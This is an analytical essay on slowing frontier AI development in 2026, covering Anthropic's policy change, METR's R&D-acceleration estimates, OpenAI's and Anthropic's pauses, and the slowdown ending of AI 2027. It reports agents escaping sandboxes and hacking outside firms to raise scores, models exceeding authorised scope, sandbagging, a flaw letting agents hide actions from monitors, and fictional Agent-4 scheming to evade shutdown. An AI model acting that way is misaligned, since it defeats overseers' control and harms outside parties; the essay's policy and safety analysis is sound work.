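Anthropic's reason for changing the policy was a collective action problem. The old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did, but the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of specific safeguards too rigid for models that didn't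 exist yet.

Anthropic has kept part of the old promise. It will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model beyond the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In all other cases it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" it.

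A rule that a company slows down only when it has clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses up its lead. But a company three months ahead can rarely have that evidence. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If every developer adopts the rule, each can keep going because the others are close, even if all would prefer a joint pause.

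The timing is also awkward. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its AI research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. There is no evidence that this difficulty caused the change. Still, a promise doesn't bind a company much if the company can rewrite it just when it may start to constrain them. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, and that a pledge it expected to break would have misled governments into thinking that companies would handle the problem alone.

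### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so they were in effect rating their own contribution.

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure how fast research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also helps people with the other 74%, research could go much faster than that without Claude's share rising.

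OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. The intern is a step toward an automated researcher, which OpenAI aims to build by March 2028. OpenAI has not promised to slow down at either point.

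METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a time horizon for each model. It records how long tasks take skilled people, then uses how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026, had one of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

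The best evidence on the speed of AI progress came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

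Anthropic's employees rated their tools much more highly. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

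The 1.9x estimate also depends on method. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. The benchmarks also mostly have answers that are easy to check, while research often doesn't.

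If the figure is right, AI research is roughly on the schedule of *AI 2027*. Assuming, as the scenario does, that algorithms make up half of progress, an overall pace of 1.9x means that they are improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, or 2.4 times if a fifth of the acceleration has causes other than AI. In the scenario, they improve 3 times as fast in January 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. A company that had scheduled its tests around such a forecast would have run them late.

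### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's tests and risks, Anthropic estimated a research speed-up of at least 1.5x, below its threshold of a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's estimate of 1.9x was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the three figures don't show that research sped up steadily over those few weeks.

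After METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said nearly the same on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. It wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

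The policy did not oblige Anthropic to stop when this happened, because the obligation applied only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of everyone else. Anthropic did later postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety.

AI also reached the threshold well before human level. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Researchers mostly used it as an assistant. For someone who wants to stop at human level, a doubling of progress is therefore a signal to prepare safeguards. It comes close to the start of the mitigation period in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, and some way before Min-H, where they would pause.

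### Whether the loop sustains itself

How long the warning lasts depends on whether the acceleration compounds. A company could get a single large gain from AI assistants and then continue at twice its earlier pace, or each generation of models could speed up work on the next by more than the previous generation did.

Two quantities decide which of these happens. Suppose each new generation makes the company's research effort 1.5 times as productive, and that ideas get harder to find, so that the next improvement of the same size needs 1.3 times as much research. Each generation then arrives 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, times as fast as the one before, and after five generations the pace has doubled. But if the next improvement needs 1.6 times as much research, each generation arrives a little more slowly than the last, and after five the pace has fallen by more than a quarter. Better AI is doing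 just as much to help in both cases. (All these numbers are invented.)

This is why Anthropic's threshold requires a trend that points to still greater acceleration. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It argued that if the gains from AI were only offsetting slowdowns elsewhere, the trend might well continue as it was. That is a reasonable definition of a self-improvement loop, but it leaves out part of the danger, because a company whose AI systems did most of the research would be exposed to sabotage by those systems even if its pace hadn't changed.

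METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's measurements are compatible with that, but a growth rate measured over about a year of models is weak evidence of how quickly ideas will get harder to find. A single measured doubling can't show whether the acceleration will continue, so evaluators would have to measure the pace repeatedly and see whether it was still rising after the first gains from AI assistance had been fully realized.

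### How a trigger can fail

A company that measures itself can choose its method. Within the range METR found, it could justify an estimate of 1.4x, which is under the threshold, or 2.9x, which is far past it. Anthropic did eventually declare that it had crossed the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that companies will always find a reason not to. But the declaration committed it to little beyond what it already planned to do. A company would have a much stronger motive to dispute the numbers if crossing the threshold meant a year without new models.

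A company can also avoid triggering a slowdown by redefining the threshold, even when each change is sensible. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in July it added the rule about a constant pace. Both changes fixed ambiguities, but they also ruled out readings under which Anthropic might have crossed the threshold sooner.

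*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the Preparedness Framework, also criticises the threshold as vague, because OpenAI never defined a generational improvement precisely or said how many months "several" is. Its main objection is that the threshold comes too late, because progress must run at five times the normal pace for months before it counts. Six months at that pace would produce two and a half years of normal progress, and the essay estimates that about three years' worth could accumulate before OpenAI had to act. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met earlier, but someone would have to recognise that a system had reached that level.

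The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A scheming model could make deliberate mistakes on a test of research skill if it expected a high score to lead to closer monitoring. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is still developing evaluations. Tests can also understate a model's ability by accident. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

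Measuring the company's actual progress is a partial defence against a model hiding its abilities, because doing bad research on purpose would slow that progress. Evaluators can also compare a model's test results with its daily work, and look more closely at a model that fails a debugging test but regularly fixes bugs in practice. This works less well once AI systems write much of the analysis. Anthropic's policy already asks developers at that stage to consider that models might have manipulated much of the key evidence about their safety.

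Even an accurate test can come too late if progress crosses the threshold between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for testing every three months, with a buffer so that the tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from being dangerous. A year later Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. It also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that nobody could yet predict how large it should be.

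Buffers run out sooner as research accelerates. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double the pace it lasts five months, and at five times the pace it lasts two. A company that publishes its risk assessment every three to six months, as Anthropic now does, could then go from safely below a threshold to well beyond it between two reports.

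There may already be a small-scale example of a company crossing a threshold before announcing it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Almost four months after that date, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold.

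### Outside judges and earlier triggers

The obvious remedy for self-assessment is to let outsiders decide. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can assess a developer well enough to change what the public knows. But Anthropic invited METR, had the right to redact, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would worsen the risks by showing other developers how to go faster.

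A public trigger based on research speed poses a dilemma, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research also shows others how to accelerate it. Evaluators with legal powers could at least see all the evidence, even if they published little of it. Under a law that Amodei has proposed, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Until such a law exists, the company decides what happens after the evaluation.

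The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a simpler rule, which is to halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon for a model has passed two months. A single published number would be harder to dismiss. But two months of work is about 340 hours, roughly twenty times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable, so someone would first have to build and time much longer tasks.

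Companies can also set triggers earlier, with milder consequences. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. Acting on expected progress, as Anthropic did in its November filing, also gains time. Treaty negotiators could limit computing power, which is easier to measure than research speed. As with early pauses, false alarms could make people ignore a later warning. A false alarm is less disruptive if the early trigger requires a modest safeguard instead of a full stop.

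A slowdown could be triggered by the training of a new frontier model rather than by a measurement of research speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has started with a waiting period, in which it will not use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei has said that the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic only has to judge whether a model advances the frontier, which is much easier than working out why progress has sped up.

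But a 14-day waiting period for each model would add little delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of AI. The waiting periods would then total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

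## How companies could slow down, and what they did in 2026

The simplest way for a company to use its lead is to stop training more capable models, move researchers and chips to safety work, and resume training shortly before a rival would overtake it. A six-month lead allows a pause of at most six months. The company could instead keep developing at half its rivals' speed, losing half a month of its lead every month, so the same lead would last a year. Either way it gives up six months of progress, and the choice depends on whether safety researchers learn more from one model that stays the same or from a series that improves slowly.

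As research speeds up, a lead runs out sooner. If a rival is behind by what used to be six months of progress, and its research has sped up by the 1.9x that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would make that progress in a little over three months. A rival with weaker AI tools would need longer, unless the leader sold it access to the same tools. So a company may have the least time at the stage when it planned to use its lead.

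### Plans B, C and D

Greenblatt's plans differ mainly in who provides the time to slow down. Under Plan B, the US government provides one to three years, and under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead. In 2025 he estimated that lead at two to nine months, and he and Larsen later widened the range to one to twelve months in their roadmap. They also apply Plan C to the case where the government would regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, but wouldn't sabotage Chinese projects.

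Under Plan D, the company keeps racing, and its small safety team has too little backing to choose when the company slows down. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the team might have to wait for the more capable models the company will build anyway, because weaker models may not be able to finish even the basic research needed for a handoff.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the ten-year international slowdown. He puts it at 75% under Plan E, in which companies make almost no effort and the best use of anyone's time is to build political will. Plans B, C and D fall between those figures. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, time and effort could cut the risk about tenfold. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of the AI companies.

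Greenblatt and Larsen want a Plan C company to use some of its AI labour to gain more time than its initial lead gives it. It could demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials who doubt them, or develop technology that would let countries check whether others are complying with an agreement. If that worked, Plan C would turn into Plan B or Plan A. Weapons research could also gain time, but Greenblatt and Larsen consider it obviously dangerous, partly because the AIs might hijack the weapons.

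### Letting a rival overtake

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that pauses and lets its competitors pass it, which they call self-immolation. The company would put all its resources into safety research and preparing for a handoff, then give its methods to whichever developer reached that point first. Giving up its lead would also show governments and competitors that the company was seriously worried, since few companies would do so for publicity.

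The main objection is that the new leader might not use the methods, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously but warn companies to be suspicious of it, because it is convenient for the leading company to believe. Even a careless developer has reason to copy an alignment method that adds little time or expense. But a developer in a race will probably skip one that makes the AI much slower or more expensive to build, and then only a company in front can make sure that anyone applies it.

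They think companies would refuse in any case, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead. They also find it quite plausible that people will look back on stepping aside as the obviously right thing to have done.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies staying in front with an argument that doesn't rest on profit, the "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers, and that this effect is strongest when Anthropic leads. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the effect still works to some extent from behind. A company deciding whether to let itself be overtaken would therefore need to know how much influence it would lose. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic runs two races at once and draws its competitors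 into both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### The pauses of 2026

No company has yet used a lead the way Plan C describes. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, mostly because their models had broken into other organisations' systems or seemed able to. Neither company was trying to hold AI at human level.

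OpenAI's pauses began with the Hugging Face incident in July. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Modal Labs. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

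On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next flagship, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking abilities.

Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had also halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the halt lasted two weeks and covered the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments better, attack them in search of weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.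 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

The second, broader pause began on 20 September, 23 days after that restart. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and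 internal use of those models on 1 October.

Before restarting frontier training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environments. Some escaped their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which they run), moved between systems, reached the live internet, or found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software as well as OpenAI's own configuration mistakes. OpenAI reported that it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by the monitors. It fixed the flaws, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that it now bars internet access during training. Research environments need such safeguards more than products do because, as OpenAI explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*,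 the models in them may not have finished their safety and alignment training.

OpenAI also held back a model it had already trained. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far. In tests that imitated the Hugging Face incident, the original Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56% of the time. This good behaviour apparently didn't carry over reliably to Astra's successor. The shelving didn't delay later models for long, as OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

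On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also got into outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

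On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, moving the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better safeguards and alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company is moving engineers from capabilities to safety in the meantime, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

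Of these steps, Anthropic's delay comes closest to giving up part of a lead for safety. The company postponed a large capability run when no incident had forced it to, and it moved people to safety work. But it set a date for starting the run and kept smaller research going.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The investigation was probably cheap for a company that trains frontier models, since experts told Fortune it used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. The monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing as the models it watches, or one extra chip for every five. If that applied to all of OpenAI's chips, the company would get about a sixth less work from them than a rival with the same number of chips and no monitoring.

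Pausing had benefits for OpenAI too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. Racing can slow down a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers if enough of them quit over it.

These pauses are limited evidence of how companies respond to competition, because no company has yet faced a pause that was about to put a rival ahead of it. If the leading companies are three months apart, an 11-day halt uses up about an eighth of the lead, and nobody is likely to overtake in that time. Anthropic's six-week pause would use up nearly half of it if all progress stopped, but Amodei expects the smaller research to make up some of the delay. He announced the pause 11 days after the company's stock market listing,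 which raised $81.3 billion. A delay before the listing might have been harder to explain to investors.

It was also fairly clear when OpenAI could resume: once its engineers had isolated environments, patched flaws and installed monitors. Even so, the August repairs didn't prevent the escape in September. A company that stopped at human level to solve alignment would have no comparable list of repairs, because nobody has agreed on how much evidence of alignment is enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Market pressure would shorten a pause, but the harder alignment is to verify, the longer a careful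 company must wait while its rivals catch up.

### Slowing down together

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to slow down is unreliable unless somebody can punish a company that breaks it. But several company leaders now claim that they would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If they mean it, each of them mainly needs good evidence that the others have slowed, so inspections could largely replace penalties. Some companies may prefer a joint slowdown while others would race regardless.

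Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had already designed such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, the other developers pause too, and they all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August might have led Anthropic to pause as well. Instead, a week later, Anthropic declared that its safeguards were good enough.

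Anthropic was nonetheless the first frontier company to call explicitly for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, in June 2026. It gave few details, but cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree, a demanding condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against that view, but a company risks little by proposing a pause if it expects nobody to accept.

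The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and wrote that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down unilaterally. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't yet asking anyone to change pace. That made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines,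 wanted companies to start designing the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now, for two reasons. First, AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, he thought that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

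Amodei also defended the timing. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that worry him. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If a slowdown gave companies an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment, he believes the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly. This resembles the argument for a pause at human level, but Amodei would not set a level at which development stops. By pacing, he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

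Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and thinks this step makes other commitments verifiable. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

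Anthropic immediately committed to working with the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and that OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. Anthropic has since begun working with them, but Mowshowitz thinks they have had less access than an employee would, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators can find serious problems even with limited access. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

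Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security worries (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a product voluntarily. It does less to address Amodei's worry, because a company can delay a release for months and still use the unreleased model to build the next one. The Hugging Face attack also happened during testing, before any question of release arose.

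Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, his objection is about feasibility, and better verification could overcome it. Otherwise, no agreement with China or Anthropic's competitors would change his mind.

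### The Accord and the proposed limits

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed it, saying it advocates steps across the industry that are similar to his first step. But the Accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for abandoning it. It also contains no commitment to slow down, so it may make a later slowdown easier to check but no more likely.

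In November OpenAI's Pachocki made a more specific proposal: the leading companies would agree on a common measure of model capability and commit not to pass a set score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure, perplexity, tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores mean better predictions. *AI Development Speed Limits* (Under30CEO, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest. (Strictly defined, perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale.) OpenAI associates scores below 0.8 with strong new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

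A single number that each company can calculate is attractive because tests of particular skills quickly go out of date as models master them. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. So a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. He hasn't proposed a first threshold. Companies would also have to trust each other's figures or let outsiders check them.

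On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Of the companies' proposals, this comes closest to holding AI at a chosen level, but that level is above human, and OpenAI has not committed to observing a limit on its own.

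### Competition law

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact among the largest AI companies to delay their products would look a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published in Lawfare, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

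A court might accept a narrow agreement, such as one to share test results or use the same outside evaluator. But companies that fear an investigation have reason to avoid coordinating even when it would be legal. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, and Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds are legally difficult and will need government support.

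Companies can avoid the problem by acting separately and hoping that others follow, as happened when OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. This works better for admitting inspectors than for delaying development, because a company that admits inspectors loses little if nobody copies it. The government could also impose a slowdown. A law passed by Congress wouldn't be an agreement between competitors, and it would bind companies that don't want to slow down.

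Amodei's proposals for legislation include a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Over the six generations of models that Häggström supposed for the sake of argument, the legally required pauses would total 360 to 540 days. That would roughly match the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but only if companies didn't make up for the pauses by working with older models.

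David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. He argued that a large developer can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, unlike businesses that build many small custom models. His objection applies most strongly to risk assessments and audits, which would have to be repeated for every model. It applies less to a waiting period between frontier models, which would mostly constrain the companies asking for it. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. By the beginning of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of these rules.

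## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In April 2025, more than a year before the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how a slowdown might happen. It follows a single course of events until October 2027, when a committee must decide whether the leading American company should keep using an AI that may be scheming. In the racing ending, the company keeps using it, and in mid-2030 a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a weaker model that people can understand and rebuilds from there, and humanity survives.

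### The evidence against Agent-4

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 reasons in neuralese, long lists of numbers that carry far more information than words and that people can't read. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. The copies share the goals of continuing to do research, gaining influence and avoiding a shutdown, and they plan to make their successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

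The safety team has only circumstantial evidence of this. When the researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so perhaps Agent-4 was using some of its ability to sabotage the work and the noise disrupted the sabotage. The team's probes, which look for particular kinds of thinking in a model's internal activity, keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. The team has also deliberately trained some models to scheme, and the company's methods could neither remove the scheming nor reliably detect it.

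In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

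OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English, where weaker models can read everything. The company has only about ten people with at least a year's experience of aligning AI that far exceeds human ability, so it brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. All the versions claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but under detailed questioning they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this knowledge so that it could use it on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

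### Going back to readable reasoning

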